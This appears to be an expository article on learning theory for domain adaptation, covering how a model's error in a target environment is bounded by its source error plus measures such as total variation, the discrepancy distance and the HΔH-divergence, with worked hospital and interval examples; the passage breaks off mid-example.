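# Bounding a model's error in unseen environments by the discrepancy between environments

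## Environments, risk and the need for a distance between distributions

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a machine-learning model can do on new data than on the data it learned from. The classical bounds assume that both sets of data come from the same probability distribution. In practice, people train a model in one environment and use it in another, and since the mid-2000s a branch of learning theory has studied what can still be guaranteed when they do. Its central results bound the error in the new environment by the error in the old one plus some measure of how much the two environments differ. Much of the difficulty lies in choosing that measure.

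Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia. The input x is a list of ten measurements from a patient's record, such as age, temperature and blood values, and the label y is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. An *environment*, which much of the literature calls a domain, is a joint probability distribution over pairs (x, y). It specifies how often each combination of measurements occurs in the hospital and how often patients with that combination have pneumonia. The first hospital's environment is the source, S. A second hospital wants to use the same classifier, and its environment is the target, T.

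A *hypothesis* h is a candidate model that maps inputs to labels. The *hypothesis class* H is the set of candidates the training procedure chooses from, for instance all linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of the ten measurements with a threshold. A *loss* function assigns a number, here between 0 and 1, to each prediction, and the *risk* R_S(h) is the expected loss of h on a random pair from S. With 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The hospital cannot compute the risk because it has only m past records. The average loss of h over those records is the *empirical risk*, R̂_S(h).

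### When training and test data share a distribution

*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) first sets out the ordinary theory. For a single hypothesis chosen without looking at the records, the empirical risk is an average loss over m independent draws from S, so by the law of large numbers it is close to its expected value, the true risk. But a training procedure picks h after looking at the records, and a large enough class will contain some hypothesis that fits them by luck. A useful theorem therefore has to cover every h in H at once, which loosens the bound by an amount that depends on how rich H is.

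The VC dimension, which takes its name from Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures richness by the worst case. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that hypotheses in H can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three well-placed points in all eight ways but can never do this for four, so their VC dimension is 3; for linear rules on ten measurements it is 11. Counting parameters is not a safe substitute, since a family of sine waves with a single adjustable frequency has infinite VC dimension. For a class of finite VC dimension d, the survey gives the following bound, which holds for all h in H together, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the records:

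R_S(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + √( (4/m) · ( d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ) ) )

With d = 11 and δ = 0.05 the added term is about 0.20 for ten thousand records and about 0.024 for a million.

Rademacher complexity instead measures the richness of H by how well it can fit random labels on average. We label each of the m inputs by tossing a fair coin, then find the hypothesis in H that agrees best with these labels. The complexity is the average amount, over many rounds of tossing, by which this best agreement exceeds chance. If, for every string of tosses, some hypothesis in H matches it, the class can fit pure noise, so a good fit to real records is no evidence that a hypothesis will generalize. If even the best hypothesis hardly beats chance, the complexity is near zero. Like the VC term, the complexity is added to the empirical risk in the bound, but it is often smaller because it depends on the actual inputs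 rather than the worst possible ones.

### What a new environment changes

Move the classifier to the second hospital and nothing in this argument becomes false. It is merely about the wrong quantity. The average loss over the records settles near R_S(h), while the second hospital cares about R_T(h). Written out,

R_T(h) = R̂_S(h) + [R_S(h) − R̂_S(h)] + [R_T(h) − R_S(h)].

VC dimension or Rademacher complexity controls the first bracket, which shrinks with more records. For a given h, the second bracket does not depend on m, so another million records from the first hospital would not change it.

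A joint distribution has two parts, the distribution of the inputs and the rule that links inputs to labels (for each x, the probability that y is 1), and either can change. Under *covariate shift*, only the distribution of the inputs changes. Suppose the classifier errs on 2% of patients under seventy and 20% of older patients, who make up 10% of the first hospital's intake and 60% of the second's. Its error rate then rises from 3.8% at the first hospital to 12.8% at the second because the second has more older patients, even though the rule linking inputs to labels is the same at both.

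The other possibility is a change in the labelling rule, which Feng and Tian (2024), in *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, call posterior drift. The second hospital's doctors may apply a stricter criterion for pneumonia, so that the same measurements receive label 1 less often. Error can then rise even if patients' measurements have the same distribution at both hospitals, and unlabelled records cannot reveal the rise, however many there are. Both kinds of change can also occur together, and usually do when a disease is more common in one place than in another.

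*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) uses the standard example in the literature, a spam filter trained on existing users' email and then given to a new user, who receives different mail but mostly agrees with the others on what spam is. Work on covariate shift requires the labelling rule to be identical for existing and new users. This paper does not, but some single rule must perform well for both if the final error is to be low.

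How useful such a bound is depends on what data the learner has. In *domain adaptation*, the learner has labelled source examples and some target examples, mostly or entirely without labels. For example, the second hospital shares its patients' measurements but not their diagnoses. The learner can compare the two sets of inputs, but not the two labelling rules. In *domain generalisation*, the learner has labelled records from several hospitals and nothing from the target, perhaps because the target hospital has not opened yet. Feng and Tian give self-driving as an example where target data are hard to collect in advance. Without target data, nobody can measure a distance between S and T, so a bound that contains one is useful only with an assumption about how the target relates to the training environments.

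### The total variation bound

The simplest way to control the second bracket is to allow for the largest difference there could be. The *total variation* between S and T is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event:

TV(S, T) = sup over events A of |S(A) − T(A)|

The total variation distance (TV) between S and T is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* (2026) notes that if someone picks S or T by a fair coin flip and draws one example from it, no guesser who sees the example can name the right distribution with probability above ½(1 + TV).

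With 0-1 loss the bound takes one line. The pairs on which h errs form an event, E = {(x, y) : h(x) ≠ y}. The source risk of h is S(E) and its target risk is T(E), so the two cannot differ by more than TV(S, T). For a general loss ℓ between 0 and 1 there is one more step. The expected value of such a quantity equals the integral, over thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that it exceeds t. Hence

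R_T(h) − R_S(h) = ∫₀¹ [ T(ℓ > t) − S(ℓ > t) ] dt ≤ TV(S, T),

because each bracket compares the probabilities of one event and the range of integration has length 1. In both cases

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + TV(S, T),

for every h and with no condition on H.

Published versions of the bound usually split the distance into two terms. The first theorem of Ben-David and colleagues bounds the target error by the sum of the source error, a distance between the input distributions, and the average difference between the two labelling functions, taken in whichever environment makes that average smaller. The split shows how much covariate shift and posterior drift each add to the bound, but it can make the bound slightly looser, because the total variation between the joint distributions is never larger than the total variation between the input distributions plus the labelling term. Their theorem also counts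 the distance between input distributions twice, because they define it as twice the largest difference in probability. Feng and Tian derive the same bound step by step without the factor of 2. Ben-David and colleagues expect the labelling term to be small in practice. That may well be right for spam detection or part-of-speech tagging, but it is an assumption about the task that cannot be checked with unlabelled target data.

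If the hospitals differ only in their share of older patients, the total variation is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the bound on the second hospital's error rate is 0.538, far above the true rate of 0.128. The bound cannot be tightened in general, though, because it is exact for some classifiers. A classifier that is wrong on every older patient and right on every younger one has error 0.1 in the first hospital and 0.6 in the second, a difference equal to the total variation. Total variation does not depend on h, so the bound must hold for this classifier as well as for the hospital's own.

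### Why total variation is the wrong distance

The first of two objections to stopping here is that nobody can reliably measure the added term. For continuous data, the obvious estimate replaces the two distributions with samples from them. The samples share no points, so the event "this point belongs to the first sample" has frequency 1 in the first sample and 0 in the second. As *Reverse Euclidean and Gaussian isoperimetric inequalities for parallel sets with applications* (2020) points out, the estimate is therefore always 1. This is true even when S and T are the same distribution.

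*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (2026) proves that, for continuous distributions, any upper confidence limit on total variation that is valid without further assumptions must be trivial, because finite samples can never rule out that the two distributions have no overlap. Informative lower limits are possible. For example, a rule that tells the two hospitals' patients apart with 80% success shows that the total variation is at least 0.6. But the risk bound needs an upper limit, and failing to find a rule that separates the hospitals does not supply one.

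Even with discrete data, detecting a difference between two distributions can take many samples. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) reports a theorem about distributions over n possible values. If the number of samples grows more slowly than n^(2/3), then for every algorithm there are two distributions with total variation ½ that it cannot tell from two identical ones. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Valiant and colleagues, 2013) later established the number needed, up to constant factors: max{ n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), n^(1/2)/ε² }, where ε is twice the total variation to detect. A patient record with thirty yes-or-no findings has about a billion possible values, so n^(2/3) is about a million. Ten more findings multiply this by roughly a hundred. These sample sizes are for telling equal distributions from distant ones, which is easier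 than estimating the distance.

Assumptions about the distributions can make it possible to estimate total variation reliably from samples. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) trains a classifier to separate samples from two distributions and converts its error rate into an estimate of total variation. It proves that the expected error of this estimate shrinks as the samples grow, provided that both distributions are Gaussian and the pair meets a further condition. Patient records are seldom Gaussian, so this guarantee seldom applies to them.

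The second objection would hold even if total variation were easy to measure. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, called it "overly sensitive" and gave the example of two distributions that differ only on real numbers whose ninth decimal is 5. For instance, the first could be uniform between 0 and 1, and the second uniform over the same interval with those numbers removed. The total variation is then 0.1 (they report 0.2 because they also double the difference), although few people would call the two different for any practical purpose.

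Suppose the first hospital's laboratory reports a blood value to three decimals, while the second rounds to two and adds a zero. The last digit is zero with probability about 0.1 at the first hospital and 1 at the second, so the total variation is at least about 0.9 and the bound is nearly vacuous. Yet a linear rule with moderate weights gives the same answer for nearly every patient with or without the rounding.

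### Measuring only what the class can detect

Both problems arise because the supremum is taken over every event. To detect changes in the process behind a stream of data, Kifer and colleagues proposed fixing a family of sets in advance and taking the largest difference in probability over those sets alone. The family might be all rectangles or all circles for readings spread over a map, or all intervals for single numbers. With intervals, the distance between the ninth-decimal pair is about a billionth instead of a tenth.

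The smaller family also makes the distance possible to estimate from samples. Kifer and colleagues show that if the family has finite VC dimension, the number of samples needed does not depend on how many values the data can take. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) gives a more general theorem for any distance that is the largest difference in mean over a class of bounded functions. The error of the sample estimate is at most a term that shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes, plus twice the class's Rademacher complexity on each sample. Total variation is also such a distance, but its class contains all events, so it cannot be estimated this way. When the sample points are distinct, any string of coin tosses matches some event, so the complexity never falls however many samples one collects.

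To bound a model's error, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), compared distributions only on the sets of inputs that some hypothesis in the class H labels 1. The reason is that a difference between hospitals that no linear rule can detect should not raise the bound on a linear rule's error. However, the set of inputs on which a hypothesis h errs depends on the true labels as well as on h, and the true labelling rule need not belong to H. Ben-David and colleagues therefore had to assume that at least one hypothesis in H has low error in both environments.

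## The discrepancy as a supremum over a hypothesis class

Comparing two environments only on the inputs where a hypothesis errs requires the true labels or a substitute for them. If the records from both hospitals are labelled, we can directly take the largest change in error rate over the class H. If the target labels are missing, we can use each hypothesis in H as a substitute for the unknown labelling rule, and take the largest change over every pair of hypothesis and substitute. Much of the later theory depends on how these two measures are related.

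### The labelled discrepancy

Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, studied data whose distribution drifts over time, such as email or financial prices. What matters there is how much the expected loss of a fixed hypothesis changes from one distribution to the next, so they took the largest such change over the class:

disc_Y(S, T) = sup over h in H of |R_S(h) − R_T(h)|

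This quantity is the *labelled discrepancy*, and every h in H satisfies R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + disc_Y(S, T). The bound needs no assumption about the labelling rules, because changes in the rule affect the risks, as changes in the inputs do. No smaller constant works for the whole class if the bound must hold both from S to T and from T to S, because H contains hypotheses whose risks change by amounts arbitrarily close to disc_Y. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri, 2023) proves a similar lower bound for one direction and finite samples, up to terms that measure sampling error.

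The pneumonia classifier's error rate rose from 3.8% at the first hospital to 12.8% at the second, so any class that contains it has a labelled discrepancy of at least 0.09. The labelled discrepancy comes close to the total variation, 0.5, only if H contains a classifier that is nearly always wrong for one age group and nearly always right for the other. A linear rule on ten measurements is unlikely to behave this way.

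A value of 0 means that every hypothesis in H has the same risk in both environments, so the error rate of any model in H measured at one hospital also holds at the other. With 0-1 loss, a value of 1 means that some hypothesis in H is always right in one environment and always wrong in the other, or that hypotheses in H come arbitrarily close to this.

The measure requires labels from both environments. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) shows how to compute it from two labelled samples by ordinary training, if there are two labels and H contains the opposite of each of its hypotheses. Flipping every source label turns the source error of h into 1 − R_S(h). Hence

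R_S(h) − R_T(h) = 1 − [ (error of h on flipped source labels) + R_T(h) ],

and the largest difference belongs to the hypothesis with the smallest sum in the bracket. One merges the two samples, gives each the same total weight, and trains on the flipped source labels together with the true target labels. If a hypothesis fits both parts perfectly, the discrepancy between the samples is 1. If training stops short of the best hypothesis, the computed value is too low.

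Someone with that many labelled target records could also estimate R_T(h) directly. The labelled discrepancy is therefore more useful for comparing training environments with one another, or for deciding how much weight to give source records when there are only a moderate number of labelled target records. Awasthi and colleagues address this weighting problem.

### The discrepancy distance

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, had already treated the case without target labels. Suppose that a single function f gives the true labels in both environments, and take the 0-1 loss. A hypothesis h errs on the region a where h and f differ, so its two error rates differ by |S(a) − T(a)|. Since f is unknown, so is the region. They therefore let every hypothesis h' in H take the place of f:

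disc(S, T) = sup over h, h' in H of | E_S ℓ(h(x), h'(x)) − E_T ℓ(h(x), h'(x)) |

This is the *discrepancy distance*. With 0-1 loss, each expectation is the rate at which h and h' disagree. The distance doesn't depend on the true labels, so we can estimate it from patients' measurements at the two hospitals alone. The definition also covers other losses, such as squared loss for predicting a number.

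With 0-1 loss, a discrepancy distance of 1 means that some pair of hypotheses disagrees on every input from one environment and on none from the other, or that some pairs come arbitrarily close to this. A distance of 0 means that every pair disagrees equally often in both environments, but S and T can still differ. For example, take the functions h(x) = wx with w between −1 and 1, and divide the squared loss by 4 to keep it between 0 and 1. The loss between two such functions at x is (w − w')²x²/4. If the source input is always 1 and the target input is always −1, the loss for every pair is (w − w')²/4 in both environments, so the discrepancy distance is 0 although the total variation is 1.

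Because of such cases, the discrepancy distance is not strictly a distance, as Mansour and colleagues note, though it does satisfy the triangle inequality. It is a distance if the hypothesis class is rich enough. Mohri proves this in the lecture slides *Domain Adaptation* for the squared loss and a class built from a Gaussian kernel, on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Up to scale, functions in this class can approximate any continuous function. If the discrepancy is 0, the squared difference of any two functions in the class has the same mean in S as in T. Every non-negative continuous function is the square of another continuous function, so it also has the same mean in both, which implies S = T.

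### When one rule is correct in both environments

The two measures are linked by a short argument. Suppose that some function f in H gives the correct label for every input in both environments. Then R_S(h) = E_S ℓ(h(x), f(x)) for every h, and likewise for T, so

|R_S(h) − R_T(h)| = | E_S ℓ(h(x), f(x)) − E_T ℓ(h(x), f(x)) | ≤ disc(S, T).

The inequality holds because (h, f) is one of the pairs over which the discrepancy distance takes its supremum. The right-hand side does not depend on h, so taking the supremum over h on the left gives

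disc_Y(S, T) ≤ disc(S, T).

The discrepancy distance is the largest labelled discrepancy that any labelling rule in H could produce on these inputs. A learner who has only unlabelled target data and knows only that the rule belongs to H cannot safely use a smaller number.

The assumption requires the rule to be the same in both environments and to belong to H. Covariate shift guarantees only the first. In the example with h(x) = wx, let the correct label be 1 everywhere. No function wx equals 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1, so the rule lies outside H. The function with w = 1 has loss 0 on the source and loss (−1 − 1)²/4 = 1 on the target. The labelled discrepancy is therefore 1, but the discrepancy distance, which uses only unlabelled data, is still 0.

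Later theorems add a term to make the inequality hold. *Private Domain Adaptation from a Public Source* (2022) bounds the labelled discrepancy by the unlabelled one plus a multiple of how badly H fits the labels in the two environments. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) still uses the supremum over pairs and adds the joint error λ, the smallest sum of source and target risk that a single hypothesis in H achieves. Computing either extra term requires target labels.

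### The H-divergence, the HΔH-divergence and the factor of two

Ben-David and colleagues started from sets rather than losses. Let I(h) be the set of inputs to which h gives the label 1. Their *H-divergence* is

d_H(S, T) = 2 · sup over h in H of |S(I(h)) − T(I(h))|.

The discrepancy depends only on the inputs, not on their true labels, and ranges from 0 to 2. At 0, every hypothesis in H gives the label 1 equally often in both environments. At 2, some hypothesis gives the label 1 to every input from one environment and 0 to every input from the other, or hypotheses in H come arbitrarily close to doing so. If the environments are two hospitals and the task is to diagnose pneumonia, such a hypothesis separates patients by hospital but is useless for diagnosis.

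These are not the sets on which a hypothesis errs, so Ben-David and colleagues built a second class, HΔH, from pairs of hypotheses in H. Each member of HΔH outputs 1 where h and h' disagree and 0 where they agree. The *HΔH-divergence* is the H-divergence of this new class:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · sup over h, h' in H of | S(h ≠ h') − T(h ≠ h') |

With 0-1 loss, this quantity is twice the discrepancy distance. This quantity needs the same unlabelled data and, like the H-divergence, ranges from 0 to 2.

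If H contains the hypothesis that always outputs 0, then any h in H disagrees with it exactly on I(h). The supremum in the HΔH-divergence therefore includes every set in the supremum for the H-divergence, so d_H ≤ d_HΔH. Without such a hypothesis, the inequality can be reversed. For example, if H contains a single classifier, the HΔH-divergence is 0 for any two environments because the classifier never disagrees with itself, but the H-divergence can be as large as 2.

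The factor of 2 is a convention that matches the L1 distance, the integral of the absolute difference between two densities, which is twice the total variation. Mansour and colleagues leave the factor out, even where they restate Kifer's distance. An HΔH-divergence of 0.2 is therefore the same as a discrepancy distance of 0.1, and a bound that adds the full HΔH-divergence instead of half of it is needlessly loose.

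The names also vary. Awasthi and colleagues use the terms *labeled* and *unlabeled* discrepancy. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on Source-guided Discrepancy* (2018) calls them Y-disc and X-disc, and *Help Me Help You* (2024) calls them the Y-discrepancy and the A-discrepancy. Mansour and colleagues trace the version for sets to a 1996 work by Devroye and colleagues, who called it the generalized Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

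### The same supremum over other functions

All these measures have one form. Choose a class F of functions and take the largest difference between a function's mean in S and its mean in T:

D_F(S, T) = sup over f in F of | E_S f − E_T f |

Statisticians call the members of this family integral probability metrics. For the labelled discrepancy, F contains the function ℓ(h(x), y) for each h in H. For the discrepancy distance, it contains ℓ(h(x), h'(x)) for each pair h, h' in H. For half the H-divergence, F is H.

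The discrepancy is the total variation distance when F contains the indicator of every event, a function equal to 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere. *A Class of Dimension-free Metrics for the Convergence of Empirical Measures* (2021) defines total variation this way. In *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification*, F instead contains every function with values between −1 and 1. The function that attains the supremum is then 1 where S has the higher density and −1 elsewhere, and the distance is twice as large.

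The *Wasserstein distance* is the discrepancy for the class of 1-Lipschitz functions, whose values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved that it also equals the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn S into T. It is small when the inputs in one environment lie close to those in the other, even if none coincide.

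The *maximum mean discrepancy* starts from a kernel k(x, z), a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The kernel determines a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, with a norm that for common kernels is large for functions that vary rapidly. F contains the functions with norm at most 1. One need not search through F, because the supremum has a closed form. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) explains it as the distance between two points in that space, each the average of the functions k(x, ·) over one environment. Its square is

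E k(x, x') + E k(z, z') − 2 E k(x, z),

where x and x' are independent draws from S and z and z' are independent draws from T. With samples, one replaces the expectations by averages over pairs.

The φ-divergences, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, are another family of measures, which depend on the ratio of the two densities. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* proves that total variation is the only non-trivial measure in both families, so no choice of H makes the discrepancy equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

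A distance of this form bounds the change in a hypothesis's risk between environments if F contains that hypothesis's loss, or a fixed multiple of it. The labelled discrepancy meets this condition by construction. The discrepancy distance is guaranteed to meet it only if one labelling rule in H is correct in both environments. The Wasserstein distance meets it for losses that are Lipschitz in the input, but the 0-1 loss is not, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at a decision boundary. Two environments can therefore be very close in Wasserstein distance while a classifier's error rate differs greatly between them.

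### One pair of environments, two classes

In one example, the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into 20 equal cells, numbered from the left. The source is uniform on the even-numbered cells and the target on the odd-numbered ones. The event "x lies in an even-numbered cell" has probability 1 in the source and 0 in the target, so the total variation is 1 and the bound based on it is vacuous.

Let H first be the class of threshold classifiers, which output 1 when x is at least some number t. Two of them disagree exactly on the interval between their thresholds, so the discrepancy distance is the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any interval. Let G(t) be the source probability of inputs below t minus their target probability. G falls from 0 to −0.1 across cell 1, climbs back to 0 across cell 2, and repeats this pattern over the remaining cells. The difference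 for the interval from a to b is G(b) − G(a), which is at most 0.1 in absolute value and reaches 0.1 on any single cell. The discrepancy distance is therefore 0.1, and the HΔH-divergence is 0.2. If some threshold labels both environments correctly, a threshold classifier with 3% error on the source has at most 13% error on the target, even though the two environments have no inputs in common.

Now let H contain the classifiers that output 1 on a union of up to ten intervals and 0 elsewhere. The union can be empty, so H includes the classifier that always outputs 0. H also includes the classifier that outputs 1 on exactly the ten even cells. These two classifiers disagree on every source input and on no target input, so the discrepancy distance for this class is 1, on the same data as before.

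The H-divergence and the HΔH-divergence differ for smaller unions. With up to k intervals, a classifier can pick out at most k cells' worth of difference, so half the H-divergence is k/10 until it reaches 1 at k = 10. Two such classifiers can disagree on up to 2k separate intervals. With k = 5, one classifier can cover the first five even cells and another the last five. Together they disagree on all ten, so the discrepancy distance is already 1, while half the H-divergence is 0.5.

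The other function classes give still other values for the same two environments:

| Functions compared | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of all events | Total variation | 1 |
| Disagreements between two thresholds | Discrepancy distance | 0.1 |
| Disagreements between two unions of up to ten intervals | Discrepancy distance | 1 |
| 1-Lipschitz functions | Wasserstein distance | 0.05 |
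| Functions of norm at most 1, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | Maximum mean discrepancy | about 0.04 |
| Functions of norm at most 1, Gaussian kernel of width 0.01 | Maximum mean discrepancy | about 0.26 |

The Wasserstein distance is 0.05 because moving every even cell one place to the left turns the source into the target. But if the correct label is 1 everywhere, a classifier that outputs 1 on the even cells and 0 on the odd cells has error 0 on the source and 1 on the target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite here, as it is for any two environments that do not overlap.

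Redko and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a plot in which source and target points are mixed together. A linear classifier fails to separate the two samples, but a nonlinear one separates them fairly well, so the same data give two very different divergences. Enlarging H can only add pairs to the supremum, so it never lowers the discrepancy. But it can lower the source error and λ, so a learner who chooses a richer class has to weigh the better fit against the larger discrepancy.

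### Symmetric measures and asymmetric transfer

Swapping S and T changes only the sign of the difference inside the absolute value, so all four measures give the same number in both directions. Awasthi and colleagues remove the absolute value because a bound on target risk needs only the largest increase from source to target. But for 0-1 loss, removing it does not change the measure's value if H contains the opposite of each of its classifiers. Replacing h by its opposite turns an error rate R into 1 − R in both environments, so it turns any increase into an equally large decrease.

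Transfer between two environments can nevertheless be much easier in one direction than in the other. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives an example with thresholds. In a simple case of it, the target is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the source has density 2x on the same interval, so source inputs are scarce near 0. The correct threshold is 0. A classifier with threshold t errs on the inputs below t, which have probability t in the target and t² in the source. The gap t − t² is largest at t = ½, where it is 0.25, and both the labelled discrepancy and the discrepancy distance equal 0.25.

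Suppose a learner trains on the source and reaches 1% error. Its threshold may then be 0.1, which gives 10% error on the target. Another learner that trains on the target and also reaches 1% error has a threshold of 0.01, which gives 0.01% error on the source. The first learner saw few examples near the true boundary, where the target has many more. In a hospital, these examples would be the borderline cases.

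The discrepancy misses this asymmetry for two reasons. First, its value comes from the threshold ½, which no sensible learner would choose after seeing source labels, because it errs on 25% of source inputs. Localised versions exclude such hypotheses. Second, the difference between two error rates does not determine their ratio. At t = 0.1 the gap is 0.09 in both directions, but the error grows tenfold in one and shrinks tenfold in the other. Hanneke and Kpotufe's transfer exponent, which here is 2 from source to target, does depend on the direction. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) compares a larger set of measures on problems that differ only in which environment is the source, and reports that most measures containing an absolute value fail to reflect the asymmetry.

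The bounds still hold, but a symmetric measure has to be large enough for the harder direction, which makes the bound loose for the easier one. In the threshold example, a learner who trains on the uniform environment can never do worse on the other, since t² is at most t, but the discrepancy bound still allows the error rate to rise by 25 percentage points.

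## Deriving the bound and estimating its terms

With labels from both environments, the bound takes one line. For every h in H,

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + disc_Y(S, T),

by the definition of the labelled discrepancy. Without target labels, a learner can use the discrepancy distance instead, but must then add a term for what the inputs leave open about the labels. Ben-David and colleagues published the first bound of this kind in 2006. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues, in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, corrected its statement slightly and gave it the form that is still standard. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, presents the same inequality as the natural starting point for the subject.

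### The bound with the joint error

Let h* be the hypothesis in H with the smallest sum of source and target risk. The joint error is that sum:

λ = R_S(h*) + R_T(h*)

The proof compares h with h* instead of with the true labels. This helps because h* belongs to H, so (h, h*) is one of the pairs over which the discrepancy distance takes its supremum.

Apart from that, the proof needs only the triangle inequality. With 0-1 loss, the inequality means that if h(x) differs from y, then h(x) differs from h*(x) or h*(x) differs from y. This holds for every pair (x, y), so it also holds on average in any environment. The proof has three steps.

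1. *Triangle inequality in the target.* R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + E_T ℓ(h, h*).
2. *Supremum.* E_T ℓ(h, h*) ≤ E_S ℓ(h, h*) + disc(S, T).
3. *Triangle inequality in the source.* E_S ℓ(h, h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*).

Substituting each line into the one before gives

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + disc(S, T) + λ.

The middle term is half the HΔH-divergence in the notation of Ben-David and colleagues. Only step 2 passes from one environment to the other, and it uses no labels. Labels enter in steps 1 and 3, through the risks of h and h*. The argument holds however S and T are related. The labels may be noisy, and the labelling rule may differ between the two hospitals, but either raises λ if it makes the best joint hypothesis worse.

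The same three steps with S and T exchanged bound R_S(h) by R_T(h) plus the same two terms. So |R_S(h) − R_T(h)| is at most disc(S, T) + λ for every h, and hence

disc_Y(S, T) ≤ disc(S, T) + λ.

The bound that works without target labels is therefore never tighter than the one-line bound that needs them.

If some hypothesis in H is correct in both environments, λ is 0 and only the discrepancy distance remains. If every hypothesis in H does badly in at least one environment, λ is large, and the bound gives no reason to expect that training on the source will produce a good target classifier. Because λ is the minimum of a sum, it is small only if a single hypothesis does well in both environments. It is not enough for one hypothesis to be excellent at the first hospital and another to be excellent at the second.

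λ also charges for errors that have nothing to do with the change of environment. Suppose the two hospitals are identical and the best linear rule errs on 20% of patients. The target risk of every classifier then equals its source risk, and the labelled discrepancy is 0. The discrepancy distance is 0 too, but λ is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so the bound allows a classifier with 20% source error to have 60% target error.

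Absolute error satisfies the triangle inequality, so the derivation carries over to it unchanged. Squared error does not: if h predicts 0, h* predicts 1 and the true value is 2, the squared error of h is 4, while the two intermediate squared differences add up to only 2. A weaker inequality does hold, (a − c)² ≤ 2(a − b)² + 2(b − c)², and with it the three steps give

R_T(h) ≤ 4R_S(h) + 2 disc(S, T) + 4R_S(h*) + 2R_T(h*).

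The structure is the same, but the constants make the result much looser.

### The twenty cells again

Suppose the interval [0, 1] is divided into twenty equal cells, with the source uniform on the even cells and the target uniform on the odd ones. H is the set of threshold classifiers, and the correct label is 1 exactly when x is at least 0.5, the boundary between cells 10 and 11. The discrepancy distance is 0.1, and λ is 0 because the threshold 0.5 makes no errors in either environment.

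A classifier with threshold 0.55 errs only on inputs between 0.5 and 0.55, which make up cell 11. That cell contains no source inputs and a tenth of the target inputs, so the classifier's source error is 0 and its target error is 0.1. The bound gives 0 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.1, which equals the target error. A learner with only source records has no way to avoid this error, because every threshold from 0.5 to 0.55 fits all possible source records equally well.

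The bound is loose for some thresholds. The classifier with threshold 0.45 errs only on cell 10, which belongs to the source, so its source error is 0.1 and its target error is 0. The bound on its target error is still 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. All the slack comes from step 2, which allows for an increase of 0.1 from source to target when the actual change is a decrease of 0.1.

Reversing 5% of the labels at random in both environments adds noise but leaves the inputs unchanged, so the discrepancy distance is still 0.1. The best joint hypothesis still has threshold 0.5, but it is now wrong on 5% of examples in each environment, so λ is 0.1. The classifier with threshold 0.55 has a source error of 0.05. Its target error is 0.14, because it is wrong on 95% of the examples in cell 11 and on 5% of the rest. The bound is 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.25. The noise enters the bound three times, once in R_S(h)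 and twice in λ.

### The best hypothesis in each environment

Mansour and colleagues derived a bound that avoids this repetition. Let h_S be the hypothesis with the lowest risk in the source and h_T the one with the lowest risk in the target. The derivation again has three steps.

1. *Triangle inequality in the target.* R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h_T) + E_T ℓ(h, h_T).
2. *Supremum.* E_T ℓ(h, h_T) ≤ E_S ℓ(h, h_T) + disc(S, T).
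3. *Triangle inequality in the source.* E_S ℓ(h, h_T) ≤ E_S ℓ(h, h_S) + E_S ℓ(h_S, h_T).

Together they give

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h_T) + E_S ℓ(h, h_S) + disc(S, T) + E_S ℓ(h_S, h_T).

The last term measures how much the two best hypotheses disagree on source inputs. The published proof applies the triangle inequality twice in the target and takes the supremum over the pair (h, h_S), so its last term is E_T ℓ(h_S, h_T) instead. Both versions are valid, so one may use whichever is smaller.

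True labels appear directly in only one term, R_T(h_T), so this bound counts noise once. In the noisy example, the threshold 0.5 is a best hypothesis in both environments, and it agrees with the threshold 0.55 on every source input. The bound is 0.05 + 0 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.15. The bound with λ is 0.25, and the true target error is 0.14.

Mansour and colleagues show that their bound is never larger than the bound with λ when the same hypothesis h* is best in both environments. Their bound then contains E_S ℓ(h, h*) where the other contains R_S(h) + R_S(h*), which is at least as large by the triangle inequality. The gap is widest when H contains a single classifier. If that classifier errs on 20% of examples in each environment, their bound gives 0.2, the exact error, and the bound with λ gives 0.6.

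They also note that neither bound is better in general, although they work out only cases that favour their own. A small example favours the other bound. Let H contain two classifiers, "always 0" and "always 1". No patient in the source has pneumonia, and 51% of patients in the target do. The two classifiers disagree on every input in both environments, so the discrepancy distance is 0.

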